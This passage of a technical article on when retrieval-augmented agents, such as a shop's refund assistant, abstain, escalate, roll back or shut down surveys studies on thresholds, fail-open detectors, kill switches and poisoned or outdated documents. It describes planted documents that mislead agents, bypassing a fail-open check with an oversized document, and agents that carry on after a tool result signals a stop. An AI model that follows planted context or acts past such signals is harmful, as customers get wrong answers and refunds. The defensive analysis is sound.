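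The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. On the answerable *Minecraft* questions, one retrieval cut the share that models declined from 9.4% to 2.7%, and Joren and colleagues also found that models declined less often with retrieval. In their study, five models abstained on 50 to 73% of the about 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context. The *DECLINECRAFT* average of 56.4% falls within that range.

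The different question sets don't explain everything. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, also measured abstention on unanswerable questions and found that search lowered it from 54.7% to 47.7% on average across nine models. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, which is still far from the large rise in abstention in *DECLINECRAFT*.

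The likely reason is that their questions are unanswerable in a different way. They ask who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, or what the capital of Georgia is, without specifying the country or the US state. A model can see the problem in the question itself, and searching only adds passages about football, tigers and Georgia. Nothing in the question about copper horse armour shows that the answer is missing, so a model needs to see the list of other armours to notice the gap. (Denying the premise is also the right response to the tiger question, because the model has good grounds for it.)

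The prompts also differed. Thakur and colleagues told every model to refuse if it lacked the answer, while Xie and colleagues tried such an instruction separately, as a remedy. On six models with search, the instruction raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%.

The two studies agree that an agent can search for too long. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its correct abstentions kept falling. For most models, wrong attempts at unanswerable questions were the most expensive outcome because the models searched repeatedly before answering.

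Whether a model abstains depends heavily on what its searches return. When every relevant passage pointed towards an answer, the models abstained on only 16 to 20% of unanswerable questions. When every relevant passage indicated that there was no answer, for example by calling the matter unknown, they abstained on 89 to 99%. But only 13 to 22% of the retrieved passages indicated this, because people mostly write down what they know. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial passages indicating that there was no answer to each question, and abstention rose by just 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked the new passages too low. A help centre might do better with a few clear pages on common gaps, such as "We don't offer refunds on gift cards", since it controls its own index.

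### Set the alarm for the whole run

Each extra search also gives a trigger another chance to fire by mistake. Suppose that a trigger fires wrongly on 5% of good searches and that one alarm ends the run. Over n independent searches, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% for one search, 19% for four and 34% for eight. To keep it at 5% over eight searches, the false-alarm rate for each search would have to be about 0.6%, and a threshold that strict would miss many real failures.

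Requiring more than one alarm may work better. Suppose the same trigger fires on 26% of failed searches. The table compares three rules over eight searches, again assuming independence.

| The run ends after | False alarm on an answerable question | Correct alarm on an unanswerable one |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 34% | 91% |
| Two alarms | 6% | 66% |
| Three alarms | 0.6% | 35% |

Waiting for two alarms before stopping keeps the false alarm rate close to that of a single search, but catches 66% of unanswerable questions instead of 26%. The real gain would be smaller, because searches within a run tend to return similar passages. If all eight searches returned the same passages, the trigger would give the same result each time, and repeating the check would add nothing.

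The same problem affects the signal that the evidence is complete. For each claim, HALT keeps the best label any sentence has received, so one false MATCH is enough to mark the claim as supported. With three sentences per search and a false MATCH rate of 1%, a missing claim would have a 21% chance of being marked as supported after eight independent searches. The actual rate was probably lower, since HALT reported complete evidence on only 6.4% of questions in the Wikipedia test.

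A developer should therefore set the threshold using complete runs, as Opoku and Banahene do for conformal risk control. One way is to collect past runs on answerable questions, record the best sufficiency score in each run, and choose a threshold that at least 95% of those runs reached. This method doesn't require the searches to be independent. Because only the best score counts, it also doesn't penalise an agent for a poor first search if it later recovers.

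The threshold is valid only for the agent and search limit used in the runs. Chandradevan and colleagues' cutoffs, for example, gave more false refusals with an agent that searched more often. With a best-score rule, more searches instead lead the agent to answer more questions it should refuse, because an unanswerable question has more chances to reach a passing score. A developer who raises the limit from four searches to eight has to set the threshold again, even if nothing else has changed.

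## What should happen after the trigger fires?

A system has many possible responses to a trigger besides refusing to answer. The table lists eight, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | When it fits | In the headphone case |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a passage | One passage is irrelevant and the rest may be enough | Remove the Bluetooth page |
| Rewrite the query | The passages are off the point | Search for "return window electronics" |
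| Try another source | The index seems to lack the answer | Look in the shop's database of terms |
| Give a partial answer | The passages support part of an answer | "The standard return period applies, but I can't find how long it is" |
| Ask the user | The answer depends on something she knows | "Are they in-ear headphones?" |
| Hand over to a person | The question matters and the agent is stuck | Pass the chat and the pages found to staff |
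| End the run | Another step could do harm or waste money | Stop before the refund tool runs |
| Disable the agent | Many runs are going wrong | Take the agent offline |

The customer never sees the first three responses. The others leave some or all of her question unanswered, at least for a while. Starting with the mild responses usually makes sense, but a planted comment demanding a refund could justify ending the run at once.

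The system should remove a dropped passage from the context, since agents tend to use passages that are left in with a warning. It then has to check the remaining passages again, because answering the question may have required the dropped passage together with one of them.

Asking the user works only if she has the missing fact. She can tell the agent which model she bought, but she is a poor source for the shop's return period.

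Partial answers also help when one message contains several requests. A freeCodeCamp tutorial describes a support agent that sent a whole ticket to a person if any part was risky. One such ticket contained five requests, four of them routine. The developer proposes splitting the ticket, answering the routine parts and flagging the risky one.

### Corrective RAG

An early method for switching sources came from Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. A small model grades each retrieved passage against the question on a scale from −1 to 1, and two thresholds divide the results into three zones. These are the thresholds for PopQA, the set of factual questions:

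| Zone | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above 0.59 | Keep the relevant parts of the passages |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below −0.99 | Discard the passages and search the web |
| Ambiguous | Anything else | Use both the passages and the web |

For the web search, ChatGPT turns the question into keywords. The system prioritizes pages from sites such as Wikipedia and filters their text with the same grading model.

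With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Corrective RAG raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% with plain RAG to 54.9%. Adding web results to every question gave 52.2%. Without trimming the retrieved text, Corrective RAG's accuracy was 49.8%, slightly worse than plain RAG. Discarding bad passages, rather than keeping them beside the web results, added only half a point.

Corrective RAG has no branch for abstaining. Whatever the web search returns, the model writes an answer.

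In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with a newer small model, Phi-3-mini. The rebuilt system answered 54.4% of 1,385 PopQA questions correctly, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG. The table shows accuracy in each zone before Yalavarthi added any outside search.

| Zone | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
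| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

The model did better in the Incorrect zone, where it answered from memory, than in the Ambiguous zone, where it worked from doubtful passages. Abstaining in both zones would have withheld about 467 wrong answers and 164 right ones. Under the cost rule, that is worthwhile if an error does more than about a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

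Adding a Wikipedia search raised accuracy in the Ambiguous zone to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. These figures are hard to reconcile and come from a single run. Yalavarthi also examined nine examples and found that the grading model mostly checked whether names in the question appeared in the passage. That may explain why it chose the Correct zone most often for questions about people's religion, even though the system answered only 5% of them correctly.

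### What another source costs

Later systems were designed to run a second search less often. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search assistant of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which declines to answer if it retrieves no relevant documents. They arranged its search methods as a cascade that starts with the method requiring the least computation and moves to the next only after an empty result. The methods requiring more computation use a language model to expand the query or to write a hypothetical answer and search with that.

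On 1,000 real queries, the methods that don't use a language model returned results 72.2% of the time, so only 27.8% of queries needed one. An earlier estimate, based on test questions written by a language model, was over 90% because those questions were longer and wordier than what people type. Hussain and Nielbo also trained several kinds of classifier to predict from the query alone which method it needed, but none worked well, so the system has to search before it decides. An empty result is a usable signal only if the system filters out weak matches.

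Switching to open web search usually finds more text, but that text may be less trustworthy. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, compared web search with the curated collection of an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. The collection held about 670 expert articles, all from 2011 to 2013, and the model often declined to answer when they fell short. With web search, the model answered more of the 287 test questions, but experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant.

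Giving the model a list of trusted sites in its prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to only 21%, so a developer who wants to restrict the sources should do it in the search code. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, a June 2026 paper on drug information, describes an agent that searched the web if its registry of sources was still insufficient at the search limit. Disabling that fallback slightly improved the quality of the agent's citations, which is another reason to be cautious about turning to the web.

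For the headphone question, the second source should be another one the shop controls, not the open web. A web search might return a reseller's policy or an old forum post about the shop.

### A control flow with every branch

The pseudocode below combines these responses for a question about the shop's rules. It allows three searches, and each zone has its own branch.

```
kept = []
query = question

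repeat up to 3 times:
    found = search(query)
    zone = grade(question, kept + found)    # HIGH, MIDDLE, LOW or ERROR

    if zone == HIGH:                        # enough to answer
        return send(answer(question, kept + found), kept + found)
    if zone == MIDDLE:                      # part of the answer
        kept = kept + found
        query = query_for_missing_part(question, kept)
    if zone == LOW:                         # nothing useful: discard found
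        query = reworded(question)
    if zone == ERROR:                       # detector crashed or timed out
        return HAND_OVER

if kept is empty:
    return ABSTAIN
return send(partial_answer(question, kept), kept)

function send(draft, passages):
    if groundedness_check(draft, passages) == PASS:
        return draft
    return HAND_OVER                        # check failed or timed out
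```

The table shows how five runs might go when the customer asks how long she has to return her headphones for a refund.

| Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW: warranty and delivery pages | MIDDLE: headphones have "the standard period" | HIGH: the standard period is 30 days | Replies "30 days" |
| LOW: warranty and delivery pages | MIDDLE: headphones have "the standard period" | LOW: gift card pages | Replies that the standard period applies but it can't find the length |
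| LOW: warranty pages | LOW: delivery pages | LOW: gift card pages | Abstains |
| LOW: warranty pages | ERROR: the detector times out | | Hands over to a person |
| HIGH: the incorrect article | | | Replies "90 days" |

The last run goes wrong because neither check can detect that the article is false. In the other four, the agent never answers from an empty context, which Noël's algorithm allowed.

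Some systems use a retry limit but still answer when they reach it. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), an assistant for a scientific facility rewrites the query for up to two more rounds, then returns its best draft with the confidence value set to a floor. This prevents endless searching, but an application that doesn't check the confidence value will present the draft like any other answer.

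### When the detector itself fails

When a detector crashes or times out, a system fails open if it carries on as though the check had passed, and fails closed if it stops. The pseudocode fails closed, since an error in either check escalates to a person. The freeCodeCamp agent also fails closed when it sorts tickets. If the signal for whether a request is in scope is missing or uncertain, ordinary code sends the ticket to a person.

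Whether to fail open depends on how often the system is right without a check. If a hand-over costs $5 and a wrong refund period costs $50, as before, failing open is cheaper only if more than 90% of unchecked answers are right. If a wrongly issued refund costs $200, that threshold rises to 97.5%.

Failing open often suits a read-only assistant, such as one that helps employees search internal documents. The employees can open the passages themselves, and the assistant can add a note that the check didn't run. But a read-only assistant can still do serious harm, for example if a medical assistant gives the wrong dose.

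An agent that issues refunds should fail closed, at least for the refund tool. During an outage, it could hold every refund for staff while still answering questions about opening hours.

RINSE took over 600 milliseconds on its slowest 5% of questions, so a 500-millisecond time limit would make at least 50 of every 1,000 questions time out. Failing closed would send all of those to staff, while failing open would let them through unchecked. If long passages slow the detector down, an attacker could also get past a system that fails open by planting a very long document, which would make it skip the check.

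### Half-finished actions

A trigger may fire after the agent has already changed something, and agents can't be relied on to stop themselves at that point. When the reason to abstain appeared only in a tool's result, the agents in *AgentAbstain* received that result and went ahead anyway at rates ranging from 29% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62% for MiniMax M2.5.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from its effects on the world. A system can always remove a bad passage and everything after it from the context, but it can undo only some of the agent's actions. A return might involve these steps:

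| Step | How to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | Nothing to reverse |
| Mark the headphones as returned | Restore the old status |
| Email a prepaid return label | Cancel the label and send a correction |
| Pay the refund | Ask the customer to pay it back |

Issuing the refund last, after every check has finished, is the safest order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the third kind.

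That authorisation can be narrow. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives the example of an agent that reads a typo in a ticket and changes the address on account 132 instead of account 123. The customer database reports success because the agent had permission to update any account. AAIF proposes a permission that covers one change to one account and expires after use. The shop could likewise issue a permission for one refund on one order, up to the price paid.

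Another option is to delay everything that leaves the system. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes software that makes reversible changes in a separate copy of the data, holds outward-facing actions in an outbox, and validates the whole task before committing any of it. In the return example, the label and the refund would both wait in the outbox. If a check found that the return period had passed, the system could discard them without contacting the customer.

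If the agent has already acted, the system can undo its steps using the saga pattern, which database researchers proposed in 1987. Each step has a matching action that undoes its effect, and after a failure the system runs these matching actions in reverse order. For example, if a check fails after the agent has sent the label, the system cancels the label, sends a correction and then restores the order's old status.

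Developers disagree about whether a language model should choose the undo steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which has a model write them when it plans the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues against this because the model may pick the wrong operation or give it the wrong inputs. A team with only a few tools can avoid this problem by having a developer write the undo steps by hand. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

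A badly timed stop can cause trouble. If the system ends the run after the bank accepts the refund but before the shop records it, another agent may pay it again. AAIF recommends recording each confirmed step and attaching a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to any action that must happen only once. If the shop sends the refund request again with the same key, the payment service recognises it as a repeat. A run has ended safely when no action is pending, the records match what happened, and someone knows what remains to be done. AAIF also advises cancelling any pending AI reply when a human agent responds, so that the customer doesn't get two different answers.

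### Circuit breakers

A single abstention is weak evidence of a fault, but a sudden run of them may mean something has broken. A circuit breaker counts failures across many runs and stops the whole system when there are too many. The name comes from household wiring, so a "closed" breaker lets questions through and an "open" one blocks them. (In "failing open", by contrast, the system carries on.) After a pause, the breaker becomes "half-open" and lets a few questions through to test whether the fault has gone. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes personal-agent software that has been in continuous use since March 2026 and includes circuit breakers.

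Suppose the shop's agent normally abstains on 10% of questions. In a block of 50, the expected number is five. If the questions are independent, the chance of 13 or more abstentions is

Σ C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.001, summing k from 13 to 50

so a breaker that opens at 13 would do so by luck in about one block in 1,000. At 5,000 questions a day, which is 100 blocks, that means a false alarm roughly every ten days. The table shows how likely the breaker is to open on any one block as the abstention rate rises.

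| True abstention rate | Chance of 13 or more in 50 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |

If an update removes half the help centre from the index, the breaker will probably open within a block or two. A fault that only doubles the abstention rate would take about five blocks on average to open it.

Real questions aren't independent. If the shop launches a new pair of headphones without writing a help page, dozens of customers may ask about them in the same hour. The breaker would open even though the index works as well as before. Someone could also trip the breaker on purpose by planting documents that make the agent refuse.

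The operator can tell these cases apart by asking the agent test questions whose answers are known to be in the index, such as the headphone refund period. If the agent abstains on those too, the index or the detector is probably broken, and all questions should go to staff. If it answers them correctly, the breaker can close again for everything except the new product.

Too few abstentions can also be a warning. If the system normally abstains on 10% of questions, the chance of no abstentions in 50 questions is about 0.5%. A run like that could mean the detector has crashed and the system is failing open, so the shop should count detector errors separately from abstentions.

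### Restricting a whole topic

An operator can also turn off answers for a type of question and leave the rest of the system running. Google did this with AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, after one recommended eating rocks. In a May 2024 post titled *AI Overviews*, the company blamed a "data void". There was little serious writing about how many rocks to eat, and the summary relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished.

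Google responded by limiting satire and user-generated content as sources, detecting more nonsensical questions, and restricting the queries that trigger a summary. It also aimed not to show summaries for hard news, where facts change quickly. People who ask those questions still get ordinary search results when the system abstains from generating an answer.

Blocking an answer for one wording or in one feature can leave it available through others. In January 2026, Google removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range for liver tests, after a Guardian investigation found them misleading. But slight variations such as "lft reference range" still produced summaries, according to a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after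 Guardian investigation* describes checks several hours later that found no summaries for the variations either, though Google still offered to answer the same questions in its AI Mode. Google disputed part of the criticism, telling Gizmodo that its clinicians had found much of the flagged information accurate.

### Switching off the agent

Companies now sell shutdown controls that apply to more than a single question. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or everything belonging to one customer organisation. Its Agent Kill Switch blocks an agent's access to models and to other agents, and logs who intervened and when. If the support agent quotes 90 days in one conversation, the operator could stop that session. If it has told several hundred people the same thing, the operator could stop the agent and leave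 the shop's other agents running.

MuleSoft also advertises a restore command that returns the agent to its state before the stop, and argues that operators therefore lose little by stopping an agent on a suspicion. That is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, but restoring an agent's state doesn't recover refunds it has already paid, and customers may have waited while it was stopped. MuleSoft is describing its own product and gives no figures from real incidents.

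ServiceNow, another business software company, favours a graduated response. In an interview for *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026), its vice president Bhakti Pitre suggested pausing and investigating an agent that has stopped producing results. She would "pull the plug" on one that is allowed to offer 10% discounts but is giving 100% after receiving an attacker's instructions. The operator also needs to know which business processes depend on the agent before cutting it off.

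The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets a human overseer halt them in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) gives the application dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

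## Why does false context get past abstention rules?

A well-written false passage often doesn't trigger an abstention rule. Suppose two shops use the same agent, and each has a help article that says customers have 90 days to return headphones. The article is correct at the first shop, but the second shop's policy is actually 30 days. If a search returns the same five passages at both shops, any rule that uses only the question and the passages gets identical input, so it must either answer both customers or abstain for both, whatever its threshold.

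Sufficient context can still support a false answer, because sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, not on the shop's actual policy. RINSE, the groundedness checks and Noël's spectral signal all measure how well pieces of text fit together, so the 90-day article can pass all of them, as can a deliberately planted false passage. To tell the two shops apart, a system needs other information, such as the model's memory, an independent source, the article's version history or the shop's own records.

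### One question, four contexts

In August 2026, Setiawan tested whether models notice false context and whether their own memory can help. The benchmark, called GRAB-RAG, has 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each question, Setiawan built up to four sets of five passages:

- **Supportive:** every passage comes from the one or two that the dataset marks as holding the evidence, with repeats to fill the five places.
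- **Degraded:** three places hold those passages. The other two hold distractors, which the retriever ranked highly but which don't contain the answer.
- **Missing:** all five are distractors.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage, edited to give a false answer, sits among four distractors.

One of these edits replaces the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer in the passage. The question is the same in all four conditions, so any change in a model's behaviour must come from the passages.

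Setiawan could make a clean edit for 532 of the 1,000 questions. In a hand check of 200 edits, 13% were incoherent, including one that made a brewery the opponent of the Republic of Indonesia. Excluding the incoherent edits didn't weaken the result.

Setiawan ran Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) under five policies each. The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets.

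| Policy | Answered, misleading context | Answered, supportive context | False abstentions, supportive | False abstentions, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context lacks the answer | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) | 8.7% |
| The same, after reasoning step by step | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Compare the answer with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
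| Compare the passages with memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

With the plain instruction to abstain, no model answered more than 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, the models answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name or date and only 3% were right. The models were arguably following the instruction, which told them to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. The edited passage contained enough information to answer, but it was false. Reasoning step by step changed little, probably because the prompt told the models to reason about whether the context was sufficient.

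The 41.6% average combines very different results for the datasets. Under the plain instruction, the models answered about 63% of the misleading Natural Questions cases and 20% of the HotpotQA ones. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often disturbs the chain of facts in a multi-hop question, which makes the edit easier to notice. A simpler explanation may be that the models sometimes abstained because half the evidence was missing, since HotpotQA questions have two supporting passages and the misleading set keeps only one. In that case, the average understates how often models answer when given a complete but false set of passages.

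### Checking against the model's memory

The last two policies check the answer based on the passages against the model's parametric knowledge. Both first run the question through the model twice, once with the passages and once without. If the model declines to answer from memory, or gives a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system has nothing to compare and keeps the answer based on the passages.

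Otherwise, the first check compares the two answers word by word and abstains if they differ too much. The second check uses a separate model, trained to recognise entailment and contradiction, to test each passage against the answer from memory, and abstains if any passage contradicts that answer.

Both checks cut the number of answers based on misleading context by about two thirds, but they also withheld many good answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions come with misleading context and the other 950 with supportive context. Compared with the plain instruction, each check would prevent about 14 answers based on false passages, but the first would withhold about 436 answers based on true passages and the second about 234. The second check's advantage mostly disappears with degraded context, which is closer to what a real search returns. With that context, both checks withheld more than half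 of the answers that the model could have got right.

The drawback is so large because true passages often conflicted with false answers that the models gave confidently from memory. On the questions with a misleading version, the models answered only 12.0% correctly from memory, and when they did answer, their stated confidence averaged about 91. The table shows how each check would work for the headphone question, where the right answer is 30 days.

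| Passage | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | Answers 30 days |
| 30 days | 14 days | Abstains, although the passage is right |
| 90 days | 30 days | Abstains, as it should |
| 90 days | 90 days | Answers 90 days |
| 90 days | No confident answer | Answers 90 days |

In the fourth row, the model's memory and the retrieved passage contain the same error, so neither check finds a conflict. If the shop's incorrect article was on the web when the developer collected the model's training data, the model may have learned "90 days" from the same page that the search now returns. In GRAB-RAG, Llama 3.1 with the second check answered 15 misleading cases from Natural Questions. None of the answers was right, and ten repeated the false name or date.

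A small shop is most likely to face the case in the last row. That case also explains why the checks barely helped Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA. The model declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, so the first check only slightly lowered the rate at which it answered when given misleading context, from 13.6% to 13.0%.

Setiawan also ran the second check on Llama 3.1 with the dataset's correct answer in place of the model's memory. On supportive context, false abstentions fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the model still answered only about 7% of misleading cases. A live system doesn't have the correct answer, but a shop may keep its refund periods in a database it trusts more than its help pages. The comparison would still need work. On degraded context, false abstentions stayed at 58.3%, perhaps because the entailment model treated some distractors as contradictions.

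### Do stronger models resist?

A larger model may still follow a false passage, even though it stores more facts and so has a better chance of detecting the error. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the accepted answer had changed. One was the former advice to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without retrieval, but got 74 of those wrong after it received a single outdated document.

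Prompts can make this worse. Without an instruction to follow the document, Llama and Qwen models lost 30% and 37% of the answers they had previously gotten right. With one, they lost 66% and 75%. Many RAG systems similarly instruct the model to answer only from the context. One model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) followed this instruction so strictly that it abstained whenever it had only irrelevant passages, even on questions it could answer from memory. The instruction prevents some invented answers, but it also stops the model from using its memory to reject a false passage.

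Telling a model to be sceptical isn't a reliable fix. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of questions correctly from memory but 42.0% with misleading context, even though it had been told the context might be wrong.

More specific prompts help models answer correctly when the retrieved context is false. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions with altered passages. It answered 63.0% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 63.7% when it reasoned step by step. An instruction to override the context when it conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%. The best prompt, which reached 78.1%, had the model write down the answer implied by the passages and its answer from memory, compare them, and examine the claim behind any conflict.

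On three Claude models, that prompt raised scores by two to five points, while plain step-by-step reasoning lowered them by three to five. Reasoning seems to help when the prompt directs it at the conflict. But established facts can't help a model check a refund period that only the shop knows.

Two other tests prevented agents from answering from memory and let them keep searching. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. The true articles stayed in the index, and each agent had up to 100 rounds to find them.

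*DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 tasks whose answers an agent must work out from several records. In one, the agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records lead to Brindle Components, but an added trade-press summary names Orison Fabrication.

| Test | Model | Right without the false document | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
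| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |

Neither test gave credit for abstaining, so a refusal would have counted as an error. But refusals don't explain most of the fall in the second test, because GPT-5.4 gave the specific false answer on 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without the added document. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better.

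The agents didn't search more in response to the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.5 tool calls without the false article and 6.6 with it, while GPT-5.4's searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5 per task. Shah and Ozgur also found that the models' stated confidence stayed high when they were wrong, so a trigger based on that confidence would rarely have fired. People could do the tasks with the same search tool, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it in a small sample.

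### Counting sources that agree

If memory is unreliable, the system can look for a second source. Suppose three sources are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote is much safer than any single source. If the other two sources copied the first, all three are wrong together 10% of the time, and the vote is no safer than a single source.

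Copying is common on the web. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the cited pages traced back to the same original source, so they didn't independently support the answer. Another 12.5% failed to mention a conflict among the search results. An abstention rule that counts web addresses would have treated many of the copied claims as confirmed.

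Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check answers more carefully. It traces each citation to its origin, looks for conflicts, and checks whether the answer gives proper weight to a source's authority and date. On 1,160 test cases, its overall grade matched the reference grade 83.9% of the time. An answer with a perfect grade could still be false, because the model grades how the answer uses its sources, and two independent sources can both be wrong.

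Agreement between sources is also the wrong test for many questions about a company's own rules. A well-kept help centre gives the refund period on one page, so an agent that required two independent sources would abstain. If staff had copied an incorrect article into the FAQ and an email template, the same agent might count three independent sources and accept the error. After a policy change, the old pages may outnumber the new one. For these questions, the system needs to identify which document is in force.

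### Dates and versions

A standard search doesn't favour the current version of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. In its opening example, an agent has stored one statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both statements match the question of which team Sagan rides for now about equally well. An embedding search ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the 468 test questions.

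Ranking the newer of the top two results first reduced that figure to 4.9%. But for 97.4% of the questions, the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated version. When Murshed had two models answer from the search results, one did worse with the reordered results. In another comparison, two storage methods returned the same top statement for every question, but only one removed the old versions. When the statements had no dates, accuracy was 29.5 points higher without the old versions for one model and 65.6 points higher for the other.

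Showing the dates may not be enough either. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the advice changed and one after, and the answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also specified when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A line such as "Valid until 31 March 2026" is therefore more useful than a publication date, at least for large models.

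Keeping expired text away from the model is safer still. The store described in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* records when each fact became valid, when it stopped being valid and what replaced it. Ordinary searches return only current facts, but old ones remain available for questions about the past.

This depends on recognising that two statements concern the same fact. In Murshed's test, a method that matched exact names put the current statement first 97.2% of the time when every statement used the full name. The rate fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. A shop can avoid the problem by giving each policy a permanent identifier that every new version keeps.

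The search code also has to use the validity field. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system for agents, marks a fact as invalid when a newer one arrives, but that its default search doesn't use the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that a revoked policy passes every check on its origin, because the company did write it. The system has to check whether a policy is still in force each time it retrieves one.

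Origin checks are also weak if the model judges a document's origin from its text. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 adopted the false summary's answer on 54.3% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the summary was written as an anonymous forum post, 84.0% when it was written as a trade-press review, and 82.7% when it was written as an official audit report. Anyone can write in the style of an audit report, so the system should take a document's origin from its own records of who published it. Even then, the shop's 90-day article would pass, because it comes from the right help centre, has a recent date, and no later version has replaced it.

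### Searching again, in a different place

The agent needs evidence from outside the help centre to catch that article. Rewording the query may return the same article, and changing the search method may not help either. When *DRNOISE* replaced embedding search with BM25, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 of the 100 tasks when the false summary was absent, and it gave the false answer on all 23 when the summary was present.

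Other changes worked better. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks GPT-5.4 got right with the false summary present, in one run per setting.

| Change | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 |
| Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records | 64 to 67 |
| A document that directly states the true answer, in place of one chain of records | 63 |
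| All the records supplied at once, with no searching | 91 |

The last row suggests that GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict once it had all the evidence, but was worse at searching for it. The specific instructions are less impressive than they look because the researchers wrote them knowing that the trap was a false summary. A developer won't know in advance what form the false document will take.

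The shop can use ordinary code to check the refund period instead of relying on the agent. The code can look up the headphones in the database that the checkout system uses, compare the refund period there with the one in the draft, and pass the question to staff if they differ or the database has no entry. This check doesn't use the model's memory, and it would catch the error from the 90-day article as long as the database has the right figure. But if somebody filled in the database from the same article, both figures will be 90 days, and the agent will send the wrong answer with what looks like independent confirmation.

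## When does abstaining do harm?

Safeguards against false context also withhold some true answers. If the shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that it can't find the refund period, she has to phone the shop, guess or look elsewhere. A false abstention like this can come from irrelevant passages, the model's training, a strict prompt or checker, or the way the system split its documents.

### Refusing what the model knows

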